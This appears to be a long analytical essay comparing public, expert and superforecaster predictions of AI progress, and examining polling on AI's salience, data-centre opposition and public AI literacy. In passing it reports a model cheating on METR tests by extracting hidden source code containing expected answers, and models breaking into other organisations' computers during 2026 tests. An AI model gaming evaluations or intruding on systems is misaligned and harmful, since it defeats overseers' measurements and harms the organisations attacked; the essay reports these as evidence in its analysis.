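$$d = \frac{t}{\log_2(H/H_0)}.$$

Going from 1.5 to 8 hours takes $\log_2(8/1.5) \approx 2.4$ doublings. The median expert said 2030. The end of 2030 was 56 months away when the survey opened, so the experts' forecast implies a doubling every $56/2.4 \approx 23$ months. The same sum for the other answers gives:

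| Group | Median for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | Median year for 8 hours | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | 2028 | 13 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | 2030 | 23 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8 months | 2037 | 58 months |

The public's two medians are hard to reconcile. They imply one doubling in the eight months to December 2026, and then about one every eight years. If the horizon kept growing at the public's own short-term rate, it would reach 8 hours around the end of 2027, ten years before the date the public gave. Superforecasters' and experts' answers imply a milder slowdown, to a doubling every 20 months for superforecasters and every 39 months for experts. All three groups therefore forecast slower growth than the past trend, which Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described as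 a little less than two doublings a year from 2019 through 2025.

A typical American may not believe both of the public's medians, because the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Suppose Ann expects 3 hours this year and 8 hours at the end of 2027, Ben expects 1 hour 40 minutes this year and 8 hours in 2037, and Carla expects 3 hours this year and 8 hours in 2040. The medians are 3 hours and 2037, as in LEAP, but Ann and Ben expect steady growth and only Carla expects a sharp slowdown.

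Still, if everyone had assumed steady growth from 1.5 hours, the same respondent would have given the median answer to both questions, and the medians would have matched. Some members of the public must have expected a slowdown or answered the second question without thinking about the first. The pattern looks like exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. It could also have arisen because people unfamiliar with software tasks guessed "ten years or so".

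### How the forecasts have fared

An AI model exceeded the public's forecast for the end of 2026 in less than three weeks. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. That result was also within half an hour of the other two forecasts.

METR published its latest results on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that progress was fast and getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cited The Information as reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

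The working-week figure is presumably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline measure, whereas LEAP asked about the 80% horizon. The current 80% horizon can be roughly estimated in two ways. Early in 2026, the best 50% horizon was about 12 hours, eight times the 80% record from which LEAP's forecasters started. If that ratio still holds, a 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of 5 hours. Alternatively, if the 80% horizon has doubled every 3.6 months since May, when it was measured at 3.1 hours, it is now close to 11 hours.

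Either way, AI has very probably passed what all three groups forecast for the end of 2026. It has also passed the 8-hour mark, or will pass it within about three months at the current pace. The superforecasters' median forecast for that mark would then be one or two years too late, the experts' three or four years, and the public's about ten years.

These horizons are not precise. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move any single horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result also depended heavily on how the testers treated runs in which the model had cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that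 contained the expected answer.

Some doublings of the AI time horizon are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a tenfold increase. Because some of the earlier growth was easy, forecasters had one decent reason to expect a slowdown. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length, so the doublings from 1.5 to 8 hours are comparable in difficulty.

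More importantly, success on METR's tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. METR warns that its tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. A 2-hour task is one that a new hire, rather than someone who knows the project, could do in 2 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their own companies. One estimate put the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September. According to Naam, that is 133 times OpenAI's real figure and 177 times Google's, which would be about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

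Naam's critics say that some of the tasks inside the companies may have been impossible, and that Anthropic, which has released less data, may be far ahead of both. But even if he is wrong by a factor of ten, AI is much less reliable at real research work than at METR's tasks. LEAP's question was about METR's tasks, and for those the public's forecast of 2037 looks badly wrong. It is a more reasonable guess for someone who took "eight hours of work" to mean an ordinary day at the office.

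### Similar growth, fewer jobs

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found no gap between the median public and expert forecasts. They surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. The median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and US economic growth of 2.5% a year, compared with the 2.0% or so that government and private forecasters typically expect in the medium run. Forecasts varied much more within the groups than between them.

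Karger and colleagues asked economists how likely each of three AI scenarios was for 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the "moderate" scenario, AI can do almost all such jobs that would take up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and can write a prize-winning book and negotiate the contract for it. The average economist gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 61.4% chance.

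These results count against the idea that the public alone fails to see the scale of AI change, but the agreement on growth is weaker evidence than it seems. Economists forecast growth near the historical norm despite expecting large advances in AI, because they thought slow adoption, an ageing population and infrastructure shortages would hold it back. Someone who has never considered any of this can reach the same figure by assuming that the economy will go on much as before.

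The public looks more alarmed than experts about jobs. In an April 2025 Pew Research Center report, 64% of the public and 39% of AI experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. But Pew asked about the direction of change, not its size, so someone who expects AI to remove one job in 200 counts the same as someone who expects it to remove half. When Karger and colleagues asked for numbers, the median member of the public expected only a small fall in the share of Americans working or looking for work, about what an ageing population would cause anyway. Many people therefore seem to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs only slightly.

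LEAP's eighth round found the same pessimism about AI's effects. 42% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and almost 70% of superforecasters. Nearly three-quarters of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, but fewer than half of the public agreed. About two-thirds of each group expected people to get worse at forming personal relationships. So compared with experts, the public expects AI to have a smaller effect and is less likely to think the effect will be good.

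Surveys in Sweden and by the Sentience Institute, an American research group, have found that some members of the public expect advanced AI soon. It is hard to know how much change these people expect. LEAP's definition of AGI is very demanding, while a person asked about "human-level" AI without a definition may think of a chatbot that passes exams and conclude that it is nearly here. Such a person could expect human-level AI within five years and still expect ordinary life to stay the same.

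### Whether experts are a fair yardstick

Several experts have recently said that their forecasts were too cautious. If they are right, the public is further behind than these comparisons suggest. In January 2026 Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March she thought this forecast was "much too conservative", because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, although the uncertainty range was 5 to 66 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week matches her high estimate, with a month of the year left.

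The latest speed-up in AI surprised even people known for expecting fast progress. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues called the speed-up "very unexpected". They now think AI will probably be able to replace a company's entire human research staff in 2027. In August, the group member with the shortest timelines had given only a 50% chance of that before 2029.

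Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the assessment concluded that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

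LEAP's experts have also been surprised. In the panel's second round, in August and September 2025, 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics (LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) describes the sample). Bazir reported that they gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, came in November 2026. One surprise is weak evidence of bias, since events given a 20% chance should happen one time in five. These cases are also not a representative sample, because people seldom write blog posts about forecasts that turned out about right.

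LEAP also had a problem with the wording of one question. The question, in its first report, used three scenarios much like those of Karger and colleagues, and the report said that the average expert gave "rapid" progress by 2030 a 23% chance. The blogger titotal pointed out that LEAP had actually asked what percentage of its own panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. LEAP worded the question that way so that it could score the answers later, but the answers depend on what experts believe about the panel as well as what they believe about AI.

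In titotal's example, someone thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. They also think the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if it is not. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then $0.23 \times 0.9 + 0.77 \times 0.2 \approx 36\%$, far above the person's own 23%. The percentage of panellists forecast to choose "rapid" is a third quantity. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too, so nobody knows what the 23% means. The institute corrected its wording. The error does not affect the results on Silver's scale or on time horizons, although the AGI question is also about what the panel will agree on.

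Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, had a more basic objection, which was that even the slowest scenario includes too much progress. Bouchard put its chance at well under one in a thousand. People who expect little progress therefore have no option that fits, and those who are unsure may assume the middle option is sensible. The same objection applies equally to the scenarios of Karger and colleagues, and may partly explain why all five of their groups, including the public, appear to expect substantial advances. Since then, the programming half of the slow scenario has come to look likely, while the household robots still look further off.

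### Fast progress, slow effects

Experts on AI are not necessarily experts on society, and their forecasts on the two subjects have differed in accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and in 2021 predicted what AI would be like in 2026. They write that his predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate", but that those about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded.

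Narayanan and Kapoor's own theory, that AI is a "normal technology", explains why this might happen. A new capability affects the economy only after developers turn it into a product, people learn to use it, and finally organisations and laws change around it. Each step takes time, and a better model does little to speed up the later ones. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are well known. Almost a year after the first "thinking" models came out, hardly anyone was using them. The theory therefore predicts slow effects even if capabilities improve quickly, and they say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it.

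Scott Alexander, another *AI 2027* writer, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor had neglected the possibility of AI improving itself. He also questioned their prediction that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuasion. He argued that evolution never selected humans for forecasting, so there is no reason to think we are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on tools, including AI, and so rises with them. On self-improvement, they answered that the obstacles lie outside the AI system and that it cannot remove them by redesigning itself.

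Results from late 2026 only partly support their view. They wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself, and METR's finding that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic makes that look wrong, or at least too confident. But AI is still weak at the work that is hardest to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised. Hong's tests of real work at Epoch AI suggest the same weakness.

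The theory is most convincing about jobs and economic growth, where AI has no effect until someone chooses to use it. It is much less convincing about accidents and attacks. During tests in 2026, models broke into other organisations' computers, which did not require any institution to retrain its staff or change the law first. Those incidents also count against Narayanan and Kapoor's separate argument that keeping AI under control does not seem particularly hard.

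Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the economy, the public may be expecting too little. They compare AI to electricity, which would put it at level 8 on Silver's scale, close to the experts' average and well above the public's 7.25. But they expect this much change to take decades, and LEAP's question was about 2040. If adoption is as slow as they think, the public could be roughly right about 2040 but wrong by ten years about what AI can do.

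## How high AI ranks as an issue, and how much people talk and act

Half of Americans are mainly worried about AI, but hardly any of them name it when a pollster asks what matters most. When the pollster reads out a list that includes AI, about a third say it is important to their vote, far fewer than say so about prices or health care. So AI ranks low as an issue in the United States, as the people giving the warnings claim. There is much less evidence on how much people talk about it. Few people take part in organised action on advanced AI, but opposition to AI data centres is widespread.

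### Asking without a list

Pollsters can measure salience by asking an open question and sorting the answers into categories, which is called coding. They can also read out a list of issues and ask how important each one is. The list reminds people of issues they had forgotten, and because they rate each one separately, they can call all of them important.

Between 10 and 12 October 2026, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,403 registered voters an open question about "the most important problem facing the U.S. today". Inflation came first at 22%, followed by presidential leadership at 14% and the economy at 12%. None of the 17 named categories was for AI, although education and the media each had one that rounded to 0%. The "other" category, which could have included AI, made up 2% of answers. In a CNN poll less than a month earlier, three-quarters of adults said the growth of AI made them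 more fearful than hopeful.

The true figure could be a little higher, because coders may file an answer about AI under something else. A man's answer that his daughter can't find office work because companies now use chatbots may be coded as "the economy", and a woman's complaint that a new data centre is to blame for her electricity bill may be coded as inflation. Some categories are also very broad. Napolitan News Service (2026) sorts its open answers with a tool built on Google's Gemini model, and one of its categories in April was "Iran + Foreign Policy + War".

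Gallup's monthly version of the question is better evidence because it has a category where AI would fit, "advancement of computers/technology". From January to July, that category stayed below 0.5% in every month except April, when it reached 1% (Gallup, 2026). In July, that meant fewer than six people out of 1,200. Gallup lets people name several problems, and July's answers add up to 133%, so few people named AI even as an additional problem. Gallup did these interviews before the warnings of September 2026, while YouGov did its interviews after them.

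Both pollsters ask about the country's problems today. Someone who expects AI to cause a disaster in 2035 could truthfully answer "inflation". A Pew Research Center question from July is fairer in this respect because it asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, reported that 29% named an economic issue, most often the cost of living, and 9% named government ethics and reform. Their chart shows only answers given by at least 4% of respondents. AI is missing from it, but so are crime, education and abortion, so an issue's absence doesn't show that Americans don't care about it.

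A question that accepts one answer also misses the issues people would rank second or third. Suppose all 100 voters in a village rank prices as the biggest problem, health care second and AI third. AI would score 0% on the open question, even though every voter ranks it above immigration, crime and war. The Associated Press and NORC reduce this effect by letting people name five problems for the government to work on. In December 2025, the most common answers were economic issues, immigration, personal finance and health care (AP-NORC, 2025).

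AI also ranks low as an issue outside the United States. In 2025, Gallup asked about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries to name their country's most important problem. The most common answers were the economy, work, governance and safety, according to Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026). Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that Americans were unusual mainly in naming politics first, which people in only eight other countries did.

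### The lists before the midterms

Three large polls asked Americans to rate a list of issues in the weeks before the congressional elections of 3 November 2026. One of them, an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults between 8 and 12 October, included AI on its list. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports the results for five issues: 85% counted the economy among the most important issues for their vote, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI.

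YouGov asked its open question on almost the same days. In a single week, 35% of Americans called AI important when the pollster mentioned it, but at most a few percent named it when the pollster didn't. The 35% also makes AI look like a higher priority than it was, because the five AP-NORC figures add up to 337%, which means the average person counted more than three of the five issues among the most important. AI was the one people most often left out. In another AP-NORC survey in late September, as Ortutay and Sanders reported, 64% said AI was developing too fast. If both samples represent the country, at least 29% of adults think AI is developing too fast but don't count it among the issues that matter most to their vote.

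*With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey that asked registered voters which issues were "very important" to their vote. The economy led at 84%. The summary also lists the future of democracy (73%), health care (68%), education (62%), immigration (59%) and foreign policy (57%). It does not list AI, although it has a paragraph on data centres.

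Gallup used a stricter measure, asking which issues were "extremely important". *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war ranked highest. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) gives 50% each for the economy and health care, apparently from the same survey. In Gallup's survey, 30% rated the construction of data centres extremely important.

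| Poll | Answer counted | Economy | Health care | Iran war | AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October | Among the most important issues | 85% | 69% | 64% | AI: 35% |
| Pew, 28 September–4 October | Very important | 84% | 68% | not in the summary | not in the summary |
| Gallup, 1–19 October | Extremely important | 50% | 50% | 47% | Data-centre construction: 30% |

The economy scored more than 30 points lower in Gallup's poll than in Pew's, probably because Gallup's wording, "extremely" important, is stronger than Pew's "very" important. A fairer comparison measures each issue against the top issue in its own poll. By that measure, AI scores about two-fifths as high as the economy, and data-centre construction about three-fifths. The comparison is rough, because the scales and samples differ and some people who rate data centres as extremely important want more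 of them, but it suggests that more voters care about data-centre construction than about AI itself.

A pollster's list can also leave an issue out. If AI is not on the list, respondents can't rate it, and a reader may mistake its absence for evidence that voters don't care about it. Pollsters choose their lists partly by what politicians and journalists are already discussing, so a new issue tends to be missing until it becomes prominent in some other way. The open-ended questions avoid this problem, and AI ranks low in those too.

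### How much people talk

There seems to be no good, regular survey of how often people discuss the future of AI with family, friends or colleagues. When people in the industry say that nobody talks about it, they may well be right, but they are mostly relying on conversations in their own social circles.

Such a survey would not be hard to run. The Yale Program on Climate Change Communication has asked Americans for years how often they discuss global warming with family and friends, and about two-thirds usually say rarely or never. An equivalent question on AI would have to separate talk about what the technology may do to society from other talk about AI, such as telling a colleague which chatbot writes the best cover letter or laughing at a fake video of the president. Because people remember conversations poorly, psychologists have volunteers wear recorders that capture short snippets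 of their day, and they could count mentions of AI in the same way.

Other figures are poor substitutes for a direct measure of how much people talk about AI. Matt Shumer's essay appeared on a great many screens, according to its view counter, but readers may not have mentioned it to anyone. People may also talk about AI often without considering it a national problem, as they do with football and their children's teachers. And people who are worried about AI may keep quiet because of who they are with.

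It is also unclear how much candidates talked about AI, but a regular survey of senior congressional staff gives some evidence of what their advisers thought. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Of those surveyed, 93% named inflation and the cost of living, while 6% named AI or data centres (7% of Democratic staff and 5% of Republican staff). If these advisers told candidates the same thing, few candidates will have made AI a main theme.

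In Pew's July survey, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, while 22% agreed with the Democrats and 23% with the Republicans. The "neither" share was no higher than 33% on any of the other 11 subjects that Daniller and colleagues list. Some of the 51% probably know what the parties propose and dislike both, but many must not have heard a position they could link to either party.

Voters may rank an issue low partly because candidates and the news say little about it. Researchers Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, about the main issues of the 1968 presidential campaign. The voters ranked the issues in almost the same order as the amount of news coverage each had received. Coverage may have shaped what voters thought about, or editors may have covered what their readers already cared about. Later experiments with altered news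 broadcasts found that coverage does influence which issues people think are important. If the same is true of AI, staff who avoid the issue because they think voters don't care may be helping to keep voters' concern low.

### Marches, petitions and votes

About 300 people marched in London against AI in February 2026, according to the organisers, and organisers seldom undercount. In February 2003, police estimated that at least 750,000 people had marched there against the coming war in Iraq. Better planning could explain only a small part of so large a difference, though the comparison is harsh because the war was weeks away and large organisations had spent months preparing the march.

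Petitions have done better, as one would expect, since signing takes only a minute. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed in the following weeks. Even if all of them were American, they would make up well under one in a thousand of the country's adults. In the institute's own poll that month, just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause. The gap between the two figures exaggerates how unwilling people are to act, because most supporters of a pause presumably never saw the petition, but it does show that a favourable poll is weak evidence of what people will do.

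Letters to legislators are harder to count, because congressional offices don't publish what their constituents write about. Votes are also hard to interpret. To vote for slowing down advanced AI in November, a person had to find a candidate who promised to do so and care about that more than about every other difference between the candidates. Daniller and colleagues found that 42% of registered voters saw their vote as one against President Trump and 22% as one for him, so AI is unlikely to have decided many votes.

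### The data centre down the road

Many more people object to AI data centres. Jones (2026) reports in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* that seven in ten Americans oppose having one in their area, including 48% who strongly oppose it. A Quinnipiac University poll in late September found much the same, with 72% against one in their community and 21% in favour.

Because of this opposition, politicians who back a local data centre risk offending people in both parties and please very few. In Pew's autumn survey, 61% of voters said they dislike elected officials who support building data centres in their area, and only 8% said they like them. Kiley and colleagues report that 75% of Democratic voters and 44% of Republican voters dislike such officials, while 14% of Republican voters like them. Residents had also organised before most of the polls showing this opposition. Data Center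 Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted 142 groups in 24 states by the spring of 2025.

Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac, told EconoTimes that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". An address matters for practical reasons. A family that learns of plans for a data centre in the field behind their house knows roughly what they stand to lose, whether that is a view, quiet nights or a lower electricity bill, and they don't have to believe a forecast about 2030 to mind losing it. They can find out when the county board will vote, and the board members live nearby and want to be re-elected. Their neighbours face the same problem at the same time, so it is easy to bring up with them, and the demand is short enough to put on a yard sign.

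Advanced AI developers work in a few offices far from most voters, there is no date on which anyone will decide whether to build the technology, and even experts disagree about what it will do. So a person who wants to object must first work out what to ask for and whom to ask.

Opposition to data centres is therefore weak evidence of concern about advanced AI. Most people who complain about noise, water or power would also complain about a steel mill. But some may oppose data centres because they object to AI itself, and data centres are the only part of it they have been asked about. The AIPI poll described earlier offers tentative support for this. Support for a local ban fell sharply when respondents could choose AI safety standards instead, even though those standards would not reduce noise. AIPI campaigns for such standards, so another pollster should repeat the test before anyone relies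 on the result.

### More pressing bills

People may give AI little attention because they have more urgent things to worry about. *Americans' evaluations of the economy remain negative* (Oliphant, 2026) reports Pew's July finding that Americans were still concerned about the costs of health care, housing, food and energy, and that concern about petrol prices had risen sharply since January. Khatib reports that petrol prices rose a further 9.1% in September alone. Someone who can't afford petrol this week can put that worry first without being mistaken about AI.

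Psychologists have a stronger version of the idea, called the finite pool of worry. It holds that people can only worry so much, so when one concern grows, others shrink. Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer proposed a limit of this kind in 1991, and Elke Weber later used it to explain why global warming alarmed so few people. In one of her examples, farmers in Argentina became less worried about the climate as they grew more worried about politics, although the climate was no safer. Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen found a similar pattern in 2010. When unemployment rose in an American state, people there searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment".

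The theory did badly in a much harder test, the Covid pandemic. Darrick Evensen and colleagues interviewed 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020. Concern about climate change had barely fallen, and people rated climate change a bigger threat than Covid. In 2023 Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues offered a way to reconcile the results. Using surveys and social media posts from the pandemic, they found that attention to climate change dropped as attention to Covid rose, but that people who worried more about Covid did not worry less about the climate. This suggests that worry is much less limited than attention, if it is limited at all. That would also explain the Google result, since searches measure attention.

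The American polls on AI fit this distinction fairly well. Pew's figure for concern about AI barely moved between 2025 and 2026, and Gallup's figure for harm rose. If worry were a fixed quantity, the Iran war and the rise in petrol prices should have pushed worry about AI down in 2026. Something else may have raised it at the same time and hidden a small loss, but people evidently can worry about petrol and AI in the same year. YouGov's open question allows only one answer, so issues compete for that answer even when people worry about both.

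It is hard to say how high AI would rank if prices were stable, because they have not been stable since chatbots became popular. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Inflation has been Americans' top issue for four years, and its importance reached a new high in October, according to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026).

Gallup's monthly figures allow a small test of whether bills alone keep people from mentioning AI. Economic problems made up 25 points of the answers in February 2026, compared with 37 in May, so if bills were the only reason, more people should have mentioned AI in February. Instead, immigration rose to 20% that month, twice its January level, and the technology category stayed below 0.5%. So although bills do take attention away from AI, people also rank several other issues above it.

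## Studies of technical knowledge and personal use

Many Americans misunderstand how chatbots work, half never use one, and few have tried the strongest models on difficult work. People who know less about AI think it is slightly less capable, as Matt Shumer's explanation would predict. But they are also more in awe of AI, more afraid of it and often more eager to use it, so knowing less doesn't seem to make people indifferent to it.

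"Not understanding AI" can mean several things. A person may know how a neural network learns but never have used a chatbot, or may ask ChatGPT for help every evening and believe that it looks the answers up. Either may be unaware that their weather app uses AI, or may never have seen an AI agent work alone for hours on a program. Surveys have measured how well people recognise and understand AI, but there is much less data on who has seen what the strongest systems can do.

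### Using AI without noticing

Maese's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* describes a Gallup survey from late 2024 in which 36% of adults said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, 50% said they had not and 14% were unsure. When Gallup asked about six common kinds of product that use AI, such as streaming services, navigation apps and weather forecasts, 99% had used at least one that week. Half of the people who said they had not used AI had used five or six of these kinds of product. Gallup (2025) reports a random sample of 3,975 adults and a margin of error of at most 2.6 points.

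The result provides little evidence about whether people underestimate advanced AI. Gallup defined AI as computer systems able to do tasks that normally require human intelligence, but a person checking for rain could reasonably think of what they are using as just a weather forecast. Learning that the forecast uses AI might even make AI seem more ordinary.

People also notice AI more than they used to. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share who think they interact with AI at least several times a day rose from 22% in February 2024 to 36% in February 2026. Some of that increase must come from greater use, and some may come from companies labeling more of their products as AI.

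### What people think a chatbot does

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a Washington think tank, asked Americans what ChatGPT does when someone asks it a question. Forty-five percent thought it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten replies. The best description, that it predicts which words come next using patterns it has learned, was chosen by 28%.

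People who think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database could well expect too little of it, since a machine that only looks things up can't write a new program or prove a new theorem. But the correct answer, that a chatbot predicts the next word, can also mislead people. Someone who learns this may decide that a chatbot is only a more polished version of their phone's autocomplete, and expect just as little from it.

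People know more about the AI failures they can see. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, showed 960 Americans scenarios in which a fictional chatbot went wrong. Participants were widely aware of failures that appear in the answer itself, such as invented facts, but often unaware of those that begin earlier, for example in how developers collect and use data. Using a chatbot can expose people to invented facts without showing them where its training data came from.

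### Less knowledge, more awe

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found in most of its seven studies that people who knew less about AI were more open to using it. Most people assume the opposite. At a large European insurance company, all 36 executives surveyed said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI. The paper measured people's knowledge with multiple-choice questions. In a sample chosen to match the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and region, the median score was 13 out of 25, and some of those correct answers were presumably guesses.

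Tully and colleagues attribute the result to a sense of magic. When AI does something that seems to need a human trait, such as telling a funny story, people who don't know how it works are more likely to agree that AI "seems like wizardry" and to feel awe, which makes them keener to use it. People who know about training data are less easily impressed. For tasks that don't seem to need a human trait, the pattern reversed, and people who knew more were keener on AI.

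Their fifth study, of 1,000 people on an online research platform, bears most directly on Shumer's explanation. It measured fear of AI and opinions of its abilities as well as openness to using it, all on seven-point scales. Compare a person who got 10 of the 17 questions right with one who got 15. On average, the one with the lower score:

- was more open to AI, by 0.2 points;
- felt more awe, by 0.7 points;
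- was more afraid of its effect on humanity, by 0.45 points;
- thought it less capable, by 0.35 points.

The last difference weakly supports the idea that people underestimate AI because they don't understand it. Test scores account for about 2% of the variation in how capable people think AI is. The other differences are hard to reconcile with the simple version of this explanation, in which people who don't understand AI are unimpressed and therefore unconcerned, because people who understand AI less are more impressed by it and more afraid of it. If the link between understanding and fear is causal, teaching the public how neural networks work would make people rate AI as slightly more capable and worry about it slightly less.

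The capability questions were about what AI can do now, such as writing a news article or flying a plane, not how much it will change. One of the other studies comes closer to measuring perceived scale. It used an Ipsos survey from late 2021 that asked people in 28 countries whether AI products would "profoundly change" their daily lives within three to five years. In the 27 countries that also had data on AI expertise, people were more likely to say yes where expertise was lower. This could be because poorer countries have fewer AI experts and more room for change. When Tully and colleagues combined this question with three others on trust and benefits, the combined figure was about 6 points lower for each doubling of a country's expertise score. Adjusting for life expectancy, schooling and income reduced the difference to about 4 points. However, the score counted things like AI job titles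 and programming activity, which are weak measures of what an ordinary citizen knows, and the survey predates ChatGPT.

The link between low knowledge and actual use also looks weaker for chatbots than for other AI tools. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalyses the one study in which people reported their past use of real products. Scoring one standard deviation higher on the knowledge test went with 32% lower odds of having tried lesser-known tools such as image generators and AI health apps. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the odds were only 6% lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot link was stronger with a different set of controls, so Inouzhe Valdes does not conclude that it is zero.

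Greater knowledge does not always go with less fear. Li and colleagues cite a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, while people who had used it tended to see its benefits. Findings may disagree because knowing about one product's faults is different from passing a general test. Knowledge and use can affect opinion in opposite ways, so it is a mistake to treat both as "familiarity".

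### Who uses chatbots, and which ones

Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey found that 49% of American adults ever use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, when the question was slightly different. 24% use them daily, and 18% are extremely or very confident in their ability to use them. Among the 51% who never use them, these were the major reasons:

| Reason | Share of non-users |
|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% |
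| Worried about their personal information | 54% |
| Don't trust the answers | 45% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% |
| Others would judge them | 3% |

So a lack of skill is not the obstacle for most non-users. Two-thirds of them said they were unlikely to start within a year. Some may have answered "not interested" because they have a wrong idea of what chatbots can do, but the survey doesn't measure how many.

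Shumer complained about people who use AI but judge it by a free or outdated model. Pew found that 44% of adults use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 6% Claude, but it did not ask who pays. The best figures on this are from August 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported how many people used its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and were then its strongest. Before the release of GPT-5, fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of subscribers to the standard paid plan used one on a given day. Afterwards the figures were 7% and 24%. They are old, but they support Shumer's premise, because for almost a year nearly everyone who formed an opinion of AI by using the free ChatGPT did so without the best model available.

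More people read the AI summaries at the top of search results (60%) than use a chatbot. Search engines have to produce these summaries quickly and cheaply, so the summaries are unlikely to show AI at its best.

Using a better model would not necessarily change many people's minds about AI. The most common use of chatbots is searching for information, and about one adult in five uses them for diet and fitness advice. Asked for a dinner idea, the strongest model will give much the same answer as a weak one. To see the difference, a person needs a difficult task and enough skill to judge the result, which is probably why so many of the people warning about AI are programmers. When Pew Research Center asked an open-ended question about what first comes to mind when people think of AI, fewer than 0.5% named AI agents.

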